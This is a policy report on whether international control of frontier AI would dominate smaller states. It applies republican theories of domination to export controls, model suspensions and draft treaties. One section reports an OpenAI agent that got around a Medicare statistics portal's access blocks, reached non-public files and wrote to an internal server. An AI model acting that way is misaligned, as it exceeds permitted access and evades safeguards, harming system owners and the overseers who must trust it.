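# Would international control of frontier AI dominate smaller states?

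## What does it mean to dominate a state?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China now develop most of them, using large amounts of compute, the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run such systems. Most proposals for international control of frontier AI would give the majority of the world's states little direct part in exercising that control. Such control might protect those states from a single leading power, or it might place them under a privileged group of powers. Distinguishing these outcomes requires an account of domination, which political philosophers have developed in some detail since the 1990s.

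In a hypothetical case, hospitals in Barbados rely on an AI model, trained and hosted by a foreign company, to read scans, check prescriptions for dangerous combinations and rank patients for specialist appointments. Under a treaty, a council of the states where the leading developers are based may suspend the model in any country that the council judges to be using it unsafely. Barbados has no seat on the council. In ten years, the council never suspends the model, and the hospitals run better than before. Yet before each important vote at the United Nations, the foreign minister asks her staff how the council's members would react to Barbados's vote.

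Isaiah Berlin and many liberals after him held that freedom is the absence of interference. On that view, Barbados has lost none. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who did most to revive the older republican idea of freedom, would say that it has been unfree for the whole ten years. The standard republican example is a slave whose owner happens to be kind or lazy. The owner may never interfere, but he could at any moment, and the slave has no say in the matter. In this sense, one party dominates another when it has the power to interfere in the other's choices and the other has no control over how it uses that power, even if it never does.

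Pettit's original definition of domination has three parts: a capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the choices open to someone else (quoted in Gädeke 2019, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*). Interference covers more than force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) lists three forms from Pettit's later work: removing an option, replacing it and misrepresenting it. The council would remove an option by suspending the model, replace one by allowing the hospitals only a weaker version, and misrepresent one by having the company alter the model's advice without telling the doctors.

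Lovett (2010), in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, starts from the relationship between the parties. People suffer domination to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, draws on both Pettit and Lovett to separate the conditions:

- The parties stand in a relationship in which what one does depends partly on what the other does.
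- One party has more power than the other and can interfere in its choices.
- The weaker party depends on the relationship. Leaving need not be impossible, but it would cost an unreasonable amount.
- The stronger party's power is arbitrary, in that the weaker party cannot check it.

A state can become more dependent even if the treaty stays the same. In the first year, the Barbadian hospitals could go back to their old methods. After ten years that would be harder, because the radiologists who used to read scans without AI would have retired and nobody would have trained replacements.

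### What makes power arbitrary

Philosophers disagree mostly about what "arbitrary" means. Arnold and Harris, in *What is arbitrary power?* (2017), distinguish three readings. For Lovett, power is arbitrary when nothing constrains it. For Pettit in his later work, it is arbitrary when the people under it do not control it. In his early work, Pettit held that power is arbitrary when nothing forces those who hold it to track the interests of the people under it, and Arnold and Harris defend this reading.

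Lovett supports his reading with a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. One group holds most of the power in a society. The others are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write its privileges down and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees, since the rules favour it. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. He was once willing to say that even apartheid South Africa might have ceased to dominate if it had kept strictly to explicit rules, though it would have remained oppressive.

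That is hard to accept, and Pettit's requirement of control explains why, because black South Africans had no part in writing the rules. But Lovett has a point that rules can protect a weaker party. If the council could suspend the model only after publishing an inspection finding and giving ninety days' notice, Barbados would be less exposed than before, whoever wrote the rule.

The interests reading is hard to apply to an international body because the council could always claim to act for Barbados's own good. Whether it dominates Barbados would then depend on who judges that good. Pettit's early answer was to count the interests that people avow or are ready to avow, but someone still has to find out what those interests are.

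Pettit and Lovett both deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination, so on either view promises do not solve the problem and checks must come from outside. Ian Shapiro, a political scientist, offers a counterexample to theories of this kind. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black children. Shapiro thinks the bully does not dominate the white children as much. Similarly, a close ally of the council's members has less to fear than a government they dislike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the example does most damage if domination is the only political evil one recognises. The ally is plainly better off, but it also has a reason to stay an ally that is unrelated to the merits of the alliance, and republican theory is good at identifying this.

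### Interference, inequality and harm

Domination often comes together with interference, inequality and harm, but each of the four can occur without the others.

A state can be interfered with without being dominated. Suppose two equally strong states set up a joint aviation regulator, with one vote each and a court of appeal. The regulator grounds one country's airline for a week over a real fault and prevents a crash. It has interfered with that country, but the country is safer as a result, the two states are equals, and both control the regulator.

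A state can be poorer than another, or suffer harm, without being dominated. Norway is much richer per person than Portugal, but it has no standing power to close off Portugal's choices, and its wealth does Portugal no harm. A hurricane that cuts the cables to two equally poor islands harms them without making them unequal, and weather dominates people only in a metaphorical sense.

The strangest case is domination without the other three. Andreas Schmidt imagines two exactly matched gunslingers in a state of nature. Either could kill the other, but neither has drawn a gun or controls what the other does. Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other. Lovett was persuaded, and by 2022 he had dropped unequal power from his list of conditions for domination, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae sets out the opposing intuition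 that if each side can credibly threaten retaliation, each checks the other's power, and it is hard to call either power arbitrary. MacRae's own view is that the gunslingers depend on each other's arbitrary will without dominating each other, because the complaint against masters and tyrants was always about unequal status.

A smaller state is unlikely to be in the position of the equal gunslinger, but the dispute affects what a remedy should look like. If Schmidt is right, giving Barbados a switch controlling the hospitals of the council's members would add a second case of domination without removing the first.

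### Keeping the idea from applying to everything

If we define domination this broadly, we risk seeing it everywhere. Any large navy could blockade Barbados, and a dozen governments could together ruin its trade. Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem: at any time, some group of people could stop any given person from acting. If that counts as domination, nobody can escape it, so there is little point in objecting to it.

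According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett holds that a group can dominate only if it has already solved the problems of acting together, or is about to. He calls such a group a latent team. A council with a secretariat, a voting rule and a technical means of suspension clearly qualifies, while a dozen governments with no shared plan do not. The penalties for acting also matter. A state that imposed a blockade would face legal and political penalties, whereas a suspension under the treaty would be lawful and bring few penalties. So a treaty can create domination where before there was only a remote possibility of interference, even if its drafters do not intend it.

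Gädeke would narrow the concept further. She holds that domination requires a social hierarchy that gives people unequal standing, so a mugger, who has only an opportunity to interfere, does not dominate his victim. By that standard, the council, with its treaty and permanent members, could dominate a state, but a ransomware gang that locked the hospitals' computers would not. Blunt rejects some theorists' stricter requirement that recognised institutions back the power, because it would exclude people held by traffickers in illegal debt bondage, who live much as slaves do although no law supports the arrangement. Blunt's broader view is more useful for AI, because a foreign ministry or a company may be able to cut off a country's hospitals without a treaty that authorises it.

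### Why a state can be the victim

Republican theorists developed this theory for individual people. Pettit extends it to states in *Legitimate International Institutions*, arguing that an international agency can stand over states as a state stands over its citizens, and then faces the same question about its legitimacy. A state is a group agent, that is, it forms policies and acts on them through offices and procedures, so it has choices that others can obstruct. When a state represents its people, those choices are also, in an important sense, the people's own. Barbadians elected the government that chose the hospital system, so anyone with power over that choice has power over them.

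A government that does not represent its people lacks this link to them. In what he calls a republican law of peoples, Pettit concludes that only representative states have a valid claim against outside domination. A military junta would have little basis for complaining on its own behalf that the council has unchecked power over it, since it holds the same sort of power over its own people.

Gädeke, in *The Domination of States* (2016), disputes this. She argues that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, also dominates its people, at least in their constitutive power, which is roughly their power to found and shape their own political order. She also argues that outsiders cannot justify dominating an unrepresentative state by saying that they do it to free the individuals inside. Her argument seems stronger for a case like the hospitals. Patients lose their scans under either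 kind of government, and a council able to dictate terms to a junta could dictate them to the elected government that replaced it. The kind of government does affect who can speak for the country, because a junta's vote or signature is poor evidence of what its people would accept.

### Smaller states and the kinds of control

In this report, a smaller state is one with no frontier AI developer of its own and no guaranteed seat or veto in the international body that would control frontier AI. The definition does not depend on territory or wealth, so it can include a middle power such as Canada as well as a small island state such as Barbados. A country may count as smaller under one proposal but not under another that guarantees it a seat.

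"Control" of frontier AI can mean four things. An authority may forbid some development, for example by banning training that uses more than a set amount of compute. It may license developers who meet its conditions. It may build the systems itself. Or it may decide how to distribute the models, the chips or the income from them.

These affect Barbados in different ways. A ban on training has little effect today, because Barbados has no plans to train a frontier system, though it closes that option for later. Licensing affects it indirectly, by determining what foreign developers may offer. A body that builds its own systems gains power over Barbados mainly if there is no other supplier, and decisions about distribution directly affect the hospital ward. How these powers are combined matters more than any one of them alone. A body that banned all rival systems and distributed its own would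 hold far more power over a smaller state than one that only distributed its own, because the ban would remove the alternatives.

The main proposals fall into three groups. A condominium is joint rule by two or more great powers, most obviously the United States and China, over a matter that affects everyone. An international AI agency would set standards for frontier AI and inspect for compliance, often on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In a joint AI project, several states would build and own frontier AI together. Supporters of these proposals usually compare them with a hegemon, a single state able to set the terms on which all others act, but an arrangement could be better than a hegemon and still dominate smaller states.

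### Four tests

We can apply the theory to an actual treaty or institution by asking four questions. These draw on Pettit and Lovett, though neither presents them in this form.

1. Exit: can the state leave at tolerable cost?
2. Rules: do fixed rules bind the deciders?
3. Shared control: does the state share in control of those rules?
4. Challenge: can the state contest a decision before someone independent of those who made it, with a real chance of changing it?

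The exit test, which comes from Lovett's condition of dependence, is whether a state can escape the council's power, which may continue after the state leaves the treaty. Even if Barbados withdrew or never signed, the council could still have the company suspend the model. Barbados escapes only if there is a supplier the council can't control or if its hospitals can manage without the model. If a state can escape, the other three questions become much less urgent.

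The rules test comes from Lovett and the shared-control test from Pettit. An equal vote among the 193 members of the United Nations gives each about half of one per cent of the total, so shared control cannot mean that each state gets its way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the same difficulty inside states, where hardly any individual citizen controls the government in a meaningful sense. Shared control could instead mean a fair share of control, but fairness is a moral notion, and Pettit had hoped to define domination without one. The test here uses fairness anyway. People will disagree about what share is fair, but much less about whether a state has any share at all.

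The work of both philosophers lends some support to the challenge test, because Lovett's thought experiment requires independent judges and Pettit wants checks that do not depend on the goodwill of the powerful. An appeal to the council that ordered the suspension would not pass the test. Speed also matters, since a favourable ruling after eighteen months would be of little use to a hospital affected by the suspension.

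The list omits unequal power for two reasons. Almost every arrangement for frontier AI will involve it, so testing for it would not help distinguish between proposals. Lovett also no longer thinks that domination requires it.

Domination comes in degrees, as do the answers to the four questions. The imagined council does badly on all four. If it had a published rulebook and an independent appeals panel, Barbados would gain real protection on rules and challenge, but it would still have had no part in writing the rules that the panel applies. Most of the domination would then be gone on Lovett's 2010 account, though a good deal would remain on Pettit's later one.

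## Who controls smaller states' access to frontier AI today?

A government such as Barbados's gets frontier AI from foreign companies, most of them American, and the US government increasingly decides what those companies may supply and to whom. No international council controls frontier AI at present. Smaller states already depend on decisions they do not make, and a fair judgement of any treaty has to start from that fact.

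### Models, compute and chips

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from the whole of Europe. Compute is similarly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of March 2025, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the combined performance of about 500 large computing clusters, and China had 15 per cent. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and companies have built a great deal since.

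Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan, with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Taiwan and the Netherlands therefore have some bargaining power that Barbados lacks. This power is limited because the United States applies its export rules to many chips made abroad with American technology.

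### Export controls on chips

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import advanced chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo could import practically none. Every other country faced a cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved buyers. This middle tier included Barbados and two NATO members, Poland and Portugal.

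The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the tiers only in November 2026, as the law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026). Countries in the middle tier gained from the withdrawal, but they had no more part in that decision than in the original one.

The November rule that rescinded the tiers is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, which had been renting American chips in third countries. A supplier now needs a US licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The embargoed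 countries include China, but also Haiti, Eritrea and Cambodia, which are not plausible rivals in AI. Few Haitian companies will want that many chips, so the practical loss is small for now.

Countries that host data centres have more at stake. Chips already installed abroad can start to need US authorisation if the operator serves different customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control bureau had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) describes the change as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority, and notes that the bureau had earlier lobbied Congress for a law granting that authority.

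Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. The department can add countries to this list. Recipients with a US headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). So a Malaysian company building a data centre in Malaysia must wait for a US licence before it can receive these chips, while a US-headquartered competitor there does not. The department has also said it could impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

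### The order of 12 June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, Washington's controls applied mostly to hardware. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company responded by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans.

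Officials feared that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the one technique the company had seen uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it wrote. But foreign users could not have told whether the order was justified, because nobody was obliged to explain it to them.

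In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for over 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

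One government suspended a model worldwide with a letter, without any treaty or council, and American organisations got access first when it relented. This is close to what the imagined council could do to Barbados's hospitals.

### What companies decide for themselves

Anthropic had already been limiting access to a related model on its own initiative. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software security flaws, too dangerous to release publicly, and gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI beyond*, citing the Financial Times, named 14 countries,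 including Canada, Germany, Japan and India. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean or Southeast Asia.

Anthropic looked for partner organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a Barbadian hospital or bank would struggle to qualify. The approach makes sense if the aim is to repair the most widely used software first, and Barbados benefits whenever a vendor fixes a program that its hospitals use. But Barbados has no say in the order of repairs, and a flaw in software written locally for its health ministry could go unfixed for a long time.

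The company does not have full discretion over access either. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, acts for 27 states but was in much the same position as any other customer. It had an invitation to join Glasswing. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that ENISA learned after the June order that access was no longer possible, although Dragos, an American industrial-security company, kept its own. The order had not explicitly mentioned the preview version, and Anthropic did not publish the criteria it was applying.

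### Britain's testers

Few states have a better claim to special treatment than Britain. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before their release. It is the best-funded government-backed body of its kind, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. But it depends on developers to share their models voluntarily.

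In September 2026 news broke that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the institute new models until US authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a US official said that the companies were American and that the White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. The request was not a legal ban. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it said only a set of US organisations had. However, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

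About two weeks later, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain evidently has some influence in Washington, but it both lost and regained access through another government's decisions. Countries without a testing institute are affected too, because they rely on what institutes like Britain's can find out.

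### An uninvited agent in Australia

A state can also be exposed to a system it never bought or permitted. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching public spending on medicine in Australia. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the blocks, reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files In First*.

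The damage appears to have been small. Information Age reports in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the portal held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no evidence its agent had accessed patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The delay bothered the government more. OpenAI discovered the entry in August while reviewing its agents' behaviour, but did not inform Australia until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

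Whether this counts as domination is debatable. OpenAI says it did not intend what its agent did, and an accident is more like a natural event than a deliberate exercise of power. Gädeke's narrower view also requires more than an opportunity to interfere. The wider relationship between OpenAI and Australia looks more like domination, because Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested agents on the open internet, and for several weeks the company alone decided whether Australia would know what had happened. Australia does have courts, an intelligence agency to investigate and a prime minister who can reach Altman, while Barbados would have fewer means of responding.

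### How the present situation does on the four tests

The November chip controls do best on rules. Commerce has published the threshold and the list of countries, and it gave data centres already serving restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence. A Brazilian operator can read these rules and plan accordingly, which users of Fable 5 could not do on the afternoon of 12 June. But the department can extend the rules to new countries after reversing its own earlier guidance, so they do not bind it very tightly. Companies' conditions of access bind the companies even less.

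Smaller states have almost no share in controlling their access to frontier AI. The department is accepting comments on the chip rule until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect, and it may revise the rule in response. Commenting gives smaller states no part in the decision, and their citizens, unlike American voters, cannot vote out the government that made it.

These cases also lacked an independent way to challenge decisions. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had switched them off, and Australia complained to the head of the company responsible. Powerful parties can often get a decision changed this way, but it depends on who will speak to them. Anthropic argued in June that governments should be able to block unsafe models only through a transparent statutory process. A company with American lawyers has some chance of getting such a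 process, far more than a foreign hospital that uses its model.

### Can a state simply switch?

These failures matter much less if a state can easily switch to another model. A defender of the current arrangement can argue that a state refused by one supplier may turn to another, and above all to open-weight models. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and nobody can recall a copy that a Barbadian hospital has already downloaded. In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that still holds, a state cut off from closed models would be only about three months behind the frontier.

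This is a good reply for the hospitals. A model several months old could probably read scans and check prescriptions nearly as well as the newest one, and a few hospitals do not need many chips. If Barbados had tested an open model in advance and kept staff who could run it, a suspension would be little more than a nuisance, and the country would have much less reason to worry about how Washington would react to its UN votes.

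The reply is weaker for cyber defence, because a state has to defend itself against attackers who may have the newest systems. In June 2026 Anthropic, an interested party, forecast that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The forecast covered closed models as well as open ones, so an open equivalent could take longer. The lag may also be longer than Epoch AI's average for abilities that developers consider too dangerous to release.

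Having several closed suppliers to choose from gives smaller states limited protection, because the leading ones mostly answer to the same government. While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved, as Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). A customer switching from Anthropic to GPT-5.6 at that point would have needed the same government's approval. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, which gives states a real alternative, but the companies could stop publishing them, or Beijing could force them to stop. A country that wants to run large models for its whole population also needs a lot of chips, which are subject to the export rules.

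Smaller states therefore have a partial exit, which is fairly good for routine uses and poor at the frontier. With a rulebook and an appeals panel, the imagined council would treat Barbados better than the June order treated foreign users, but Barbados would still have no say in the rules. The council's treaty might also ban the release of open weights above some capability level, perhaps for good safety reasons, which would leave Barbados with fewer ways to escape the council's decisions. Smaller states could therefore be less dominated under a treaty than they are today, but still dominated.

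## What could the leading members of a treaty or agency do to other states?

The council that can switch off Barbados's hospitals is imaginary, and its powers were chosen to suit the example. Real proposals are more specific, some much more than others. One is a complete draft treaty with fifteen articles, while another describes its institution in a single sentence. They differ widely in what they would let their leading members do to other states.

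In a second example, the health ministry of a country of five million people, about the population of Costa Rica, wants to buy 500 Nvidia H100 chips to train models on its patients' scans and genetic data. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $16 million. A cluster of that size is useful for medical research, but the largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s.

### A ban run by two governments

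*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and think such a system would plausibly cause human extinction. They offer the draft as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate their own version.

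The treaty works mainly by limiting compute. No state may allow a training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A state must report runs of at least 10^22 operations in advance and obtain approval for them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The treaty also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to train or more capable.

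The treaty's governing body, an Executive Council, begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. The Council appoints the director of a technical body that does the daily work, and either member can veto that body's decisions. The Council also decides whether to inspect a suspected site and whether a state has broken the treaty. If it finds a violation, it can call for sanctions or require the state to give up its AI hardware.

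Other parties can take part in a few ways. Each sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, but the draft contains no voting rule for that division, and either Council member could veto the result. The Council may invite states of its choosing to join its debates. All parties may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change the text. Any party may recommend an amendment, which the Council must consider but need not adopt.

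The amendment rule gives the Council its greatest power. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, and nobody else has to ratify it. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the Council's agreement. Under the text as drafted, two governments could tighten the limits on hospitals or exempt themselves from the ban, and every other party would be bound by changes it had not agreed to.

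The Council's designers expect it to admit more states that have significant power or particular leverage over AI, but it acts by consensus, so either founder could keep a newcomer out. Even a state that joined would not have equal powers, because the draft gives some to the United States and China by name. Inspectors from both countries must approve, in writing and on site, every training run above 10^22 operations anywhere in the treaty's territory. The technical body must also share everything it learns with those two governments.

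### Staying out and leaving

The draft has no article on how a state joins. Its provisions for states that stay out are much fuller.

Under the draft, only members may own large AI clusters or the means of making AI chips, and members must by default refuse to sell either to outsiders. They also need the technical body's authorisation to sell outsiders other advanced chips. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, but Scher and colleagues add that members could cut this off if necessary, along with access to AI models over the internet.

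If a state, whether a member or an outsider, seems to be working towards superintelligence, members can impose sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. As a last resort, any party may take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These actions must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and it may not seek territory or regime change. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

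The attacking state judges the evidence itself, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. Because the Council decides by consensus, it could not fault an American or Chinese strike unless the government responsible agreed. Smaller parties have the same formal right to use force, but a state like Costa Rica is very unlikely to disable a data centre in Virginia.

One of the draft's definitions extends these powers further by presuming that AI development beyond the training limits, without the technical body's authorisation, aims at superintelligence. An outsider that trained an oversized model of cancer genetics would therefore be treated as trying to build superintelligence, which the preamble warns would kill all people. It might well persuade others that it was not, but it would have to do so under threat of force.

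Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a party may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must place every cluster above the 16-chip limit, and its equipment for making advanced chips, under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. Even then, it may face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than those they could readily find in past treaties. They want withdrawal to be hard because one state that left to race for superintelligence could lead others to do the same. On paper, the same terms apply to the United States and China, but it would be hard to force either to surrender its data centres if it left.

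### Five hundred chips under the draft treaty

If the health ministry's country has joined, the ministry will probably get its chips, because the draft encourages medical AI research and presumes approval for sales between parties. The ministry must give the technical body 14 days' notice of delivery, keep the chips in a declared facility and accept continuous monitoring there.

Training is more difficult. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate, 500 chips would reach the first figure in under six hours and the second in about 23 days. Almost any serious project would therefore need signatures from an American and a Chinese inspector. The ministry would also have to show the technical body its code and give supervised access to all its training data, in this case patients' records. Inspectors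 would not be allowed to take the data away.

A lower limit of 10^23 operations, or a little over two days on the whole cluster, applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. A ministry with little money would most likely take this route, adapting an open-weight model to local scans. Most medical projects would probably fit within the limit. For larger ones, the technical body can grant exemptions for medical technology, but either Council member can veto these too.

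On most days this might be no worse than dealing with a strict domestic regulator. But the American inspector could decline to sign in the week before an important UN vote. The draft doesn't specify grounds for refusing or set a deadline for her decision. The ministry can take the dispute to the Council, where her government has a veto. The draft also permits monitoring hardware that would let the Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how a country was using them. With this hardware, the two governments together could switch off a cluster that the ministry owns.

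If the country had stayed out, it could not count on being able to buy the chips. It could rent the same computing power abroad, but only as long as the members allowed it. Membership is clearly the better choice, and this is part of the design. Scher and colleagues describe the ability to keep and use chips as an incentive to join. Their proposal includes no duty to share models or the income from them.

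### The case for a small council

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for starting with two members. The United States and China have most of the frontier AI industry, so no agreement can work without them, and the distribution of authority should reflect that. A treaty can also adapt faster to changing technology if few parties must agree to modify it. And because the two governments distrust each other, each will want to use its own inspectors and intelligence services to check compliance. The draft leaves the Council's eventual size to negotiation, in which Scher and colleagues expect states to bargain from their relative strength.

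They have a separate argument for extending the ban beyond the United States and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Since they believe superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, they conclude that the ban must cover every state.

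If they are right about the danger, it is a strong reason to bind every state, including ones that object, but it doesn't settle who should write and apply the rules. The argument from power shows that the United States and China must each be able to refuse a change, not that theirs should be the only consent required. A treaty could also require the consent of most other parties.

The need for speed is a good argument for emergency powers, and the draft already lets the director change the training limits immediately, for thirty days, before the Council must approve. Amending the treaty's purposes doesn't require the same speed. Distrust is a better argument. The United States and China might each suspect the other of hiding a project in a friendly third country. Both would then want to inspect foreign clusters, although a hospital with 500 chips is an unlikely place to hide one.

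### Withholding chips from states that do not comply

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes two linked institutions that would let frontier development continue under supervision. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting the most advanced AI chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards.

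He gives no voting rule for either, so one has to infer their leaders from how he expects them to grow. He expects the agency to develop out of the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and a network of government testing institutes, whose members he lists as ten countries and the European Union. He thinks it would more likely consist of American allies than include China. The chips agreement needs fewer participants. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could make it work by themselves, because the critical companies are there.

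Belfield expects other states to join the agreement "whether they initially agreed with it or not", because they would want to keep their access to chips. He is probably right, but they would have to choose between joining and being excluded, because the open market they might have preferred to both would no longer be available.

A state that did not comply could no longer build up large amounts of advanced compute. Stockpiling would help little, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive at the frontier. As a defence against smuggling, Belfield suggests that a later phase of the plan could add hardware that slows or stops a chip unless it regularly receives a signed certificate from another party. The same mechanism could stop chips that a ministry had bought legally, if its government later fell out with the party that signs the certificates.

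The penalties are still much milder than those in the superintelligence treaty. He proposes no military action, and exporters could reassess a state that came into compliance. There is also no formal withdrawal procedure, and a state that left would mainly lose future deliveries.

The agency's oversight of training would hardly affect the health ministry. The rules that Belfield builds on give extra scrutiny to training runs above 10^26 operations, which 500 H100s would take more than six years to reach. But the ministry might not be able to buy the chips. In one passage, Belfield proposes restricting exports of "large quantities", which would presumably not include 500 chips. In his summary, he proposes barring non-compliant states from importing advanced chips and doesn't mention quantity, so the ministry couldn't buy them if its country didn't comply. To be sure of getting the chips, the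 country would have to regulate frontier AI and track its advanced chips, even though it has no company that could build a frontier system.

Belfield concedes that critics could see an unfair divide between states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent the limits. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world market and both US parties support them, while his agreement would offer excluded states a way back in.

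He wrote this in September 2024, before Washington introduced and then abandoned its three-tier system. The reply is still persuasive after the rule of November 2026, because a published standard that a country can meet is easier to accept than a list that one department can extend. But that advantage depends on who decides whether a country has met the standard. Belfield proposes that the agency shape the standards and help with monitoring, but does not settle whether the agency or the exporting governments would decide. If the exporters did, Washington could keep much of its present discretion by presenting its choices as compliance decisions.

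### Certifying countries

In 2023, Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would monitor and certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield considers this earlier proposal the closest to his own and compares the organisation to the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and controls on money laundering. His agency would instead monitor firms and facilities such as data centres, and might inspect them itself, but he sees this as a difference of degree.

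This could be the least intrusive arrangement for the health ministry. The ministry would ask its own country's regulator for permission, under a law its own parliament had passed. The international body would check whether that law and its enforcement were good enough, and would have less reason to send inspectors to look at patients' records.

A failed assessment affects everyone in the country, including a hospital that did nothing wrong. Belfield notes that the aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering bodies have no nonproliferation regime behind them, but certification can still hurt without one. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has about 40 members and publishes lists of countries whose controls it considers weak. Barbados is not a member, but it was on one of these lists from 2020 to 2024. Being listed makes foreign banks warier of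 a country's customers, whatever the formal penalty. An AI certificate could become similarly important if chip suppliers or cloud companies began to ask for it.

### The institution in the Call for Control

The newest and least developed proposal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by leaders of 20 states and the European Commission, none of them from the United States or China. In its third point, the leaders ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

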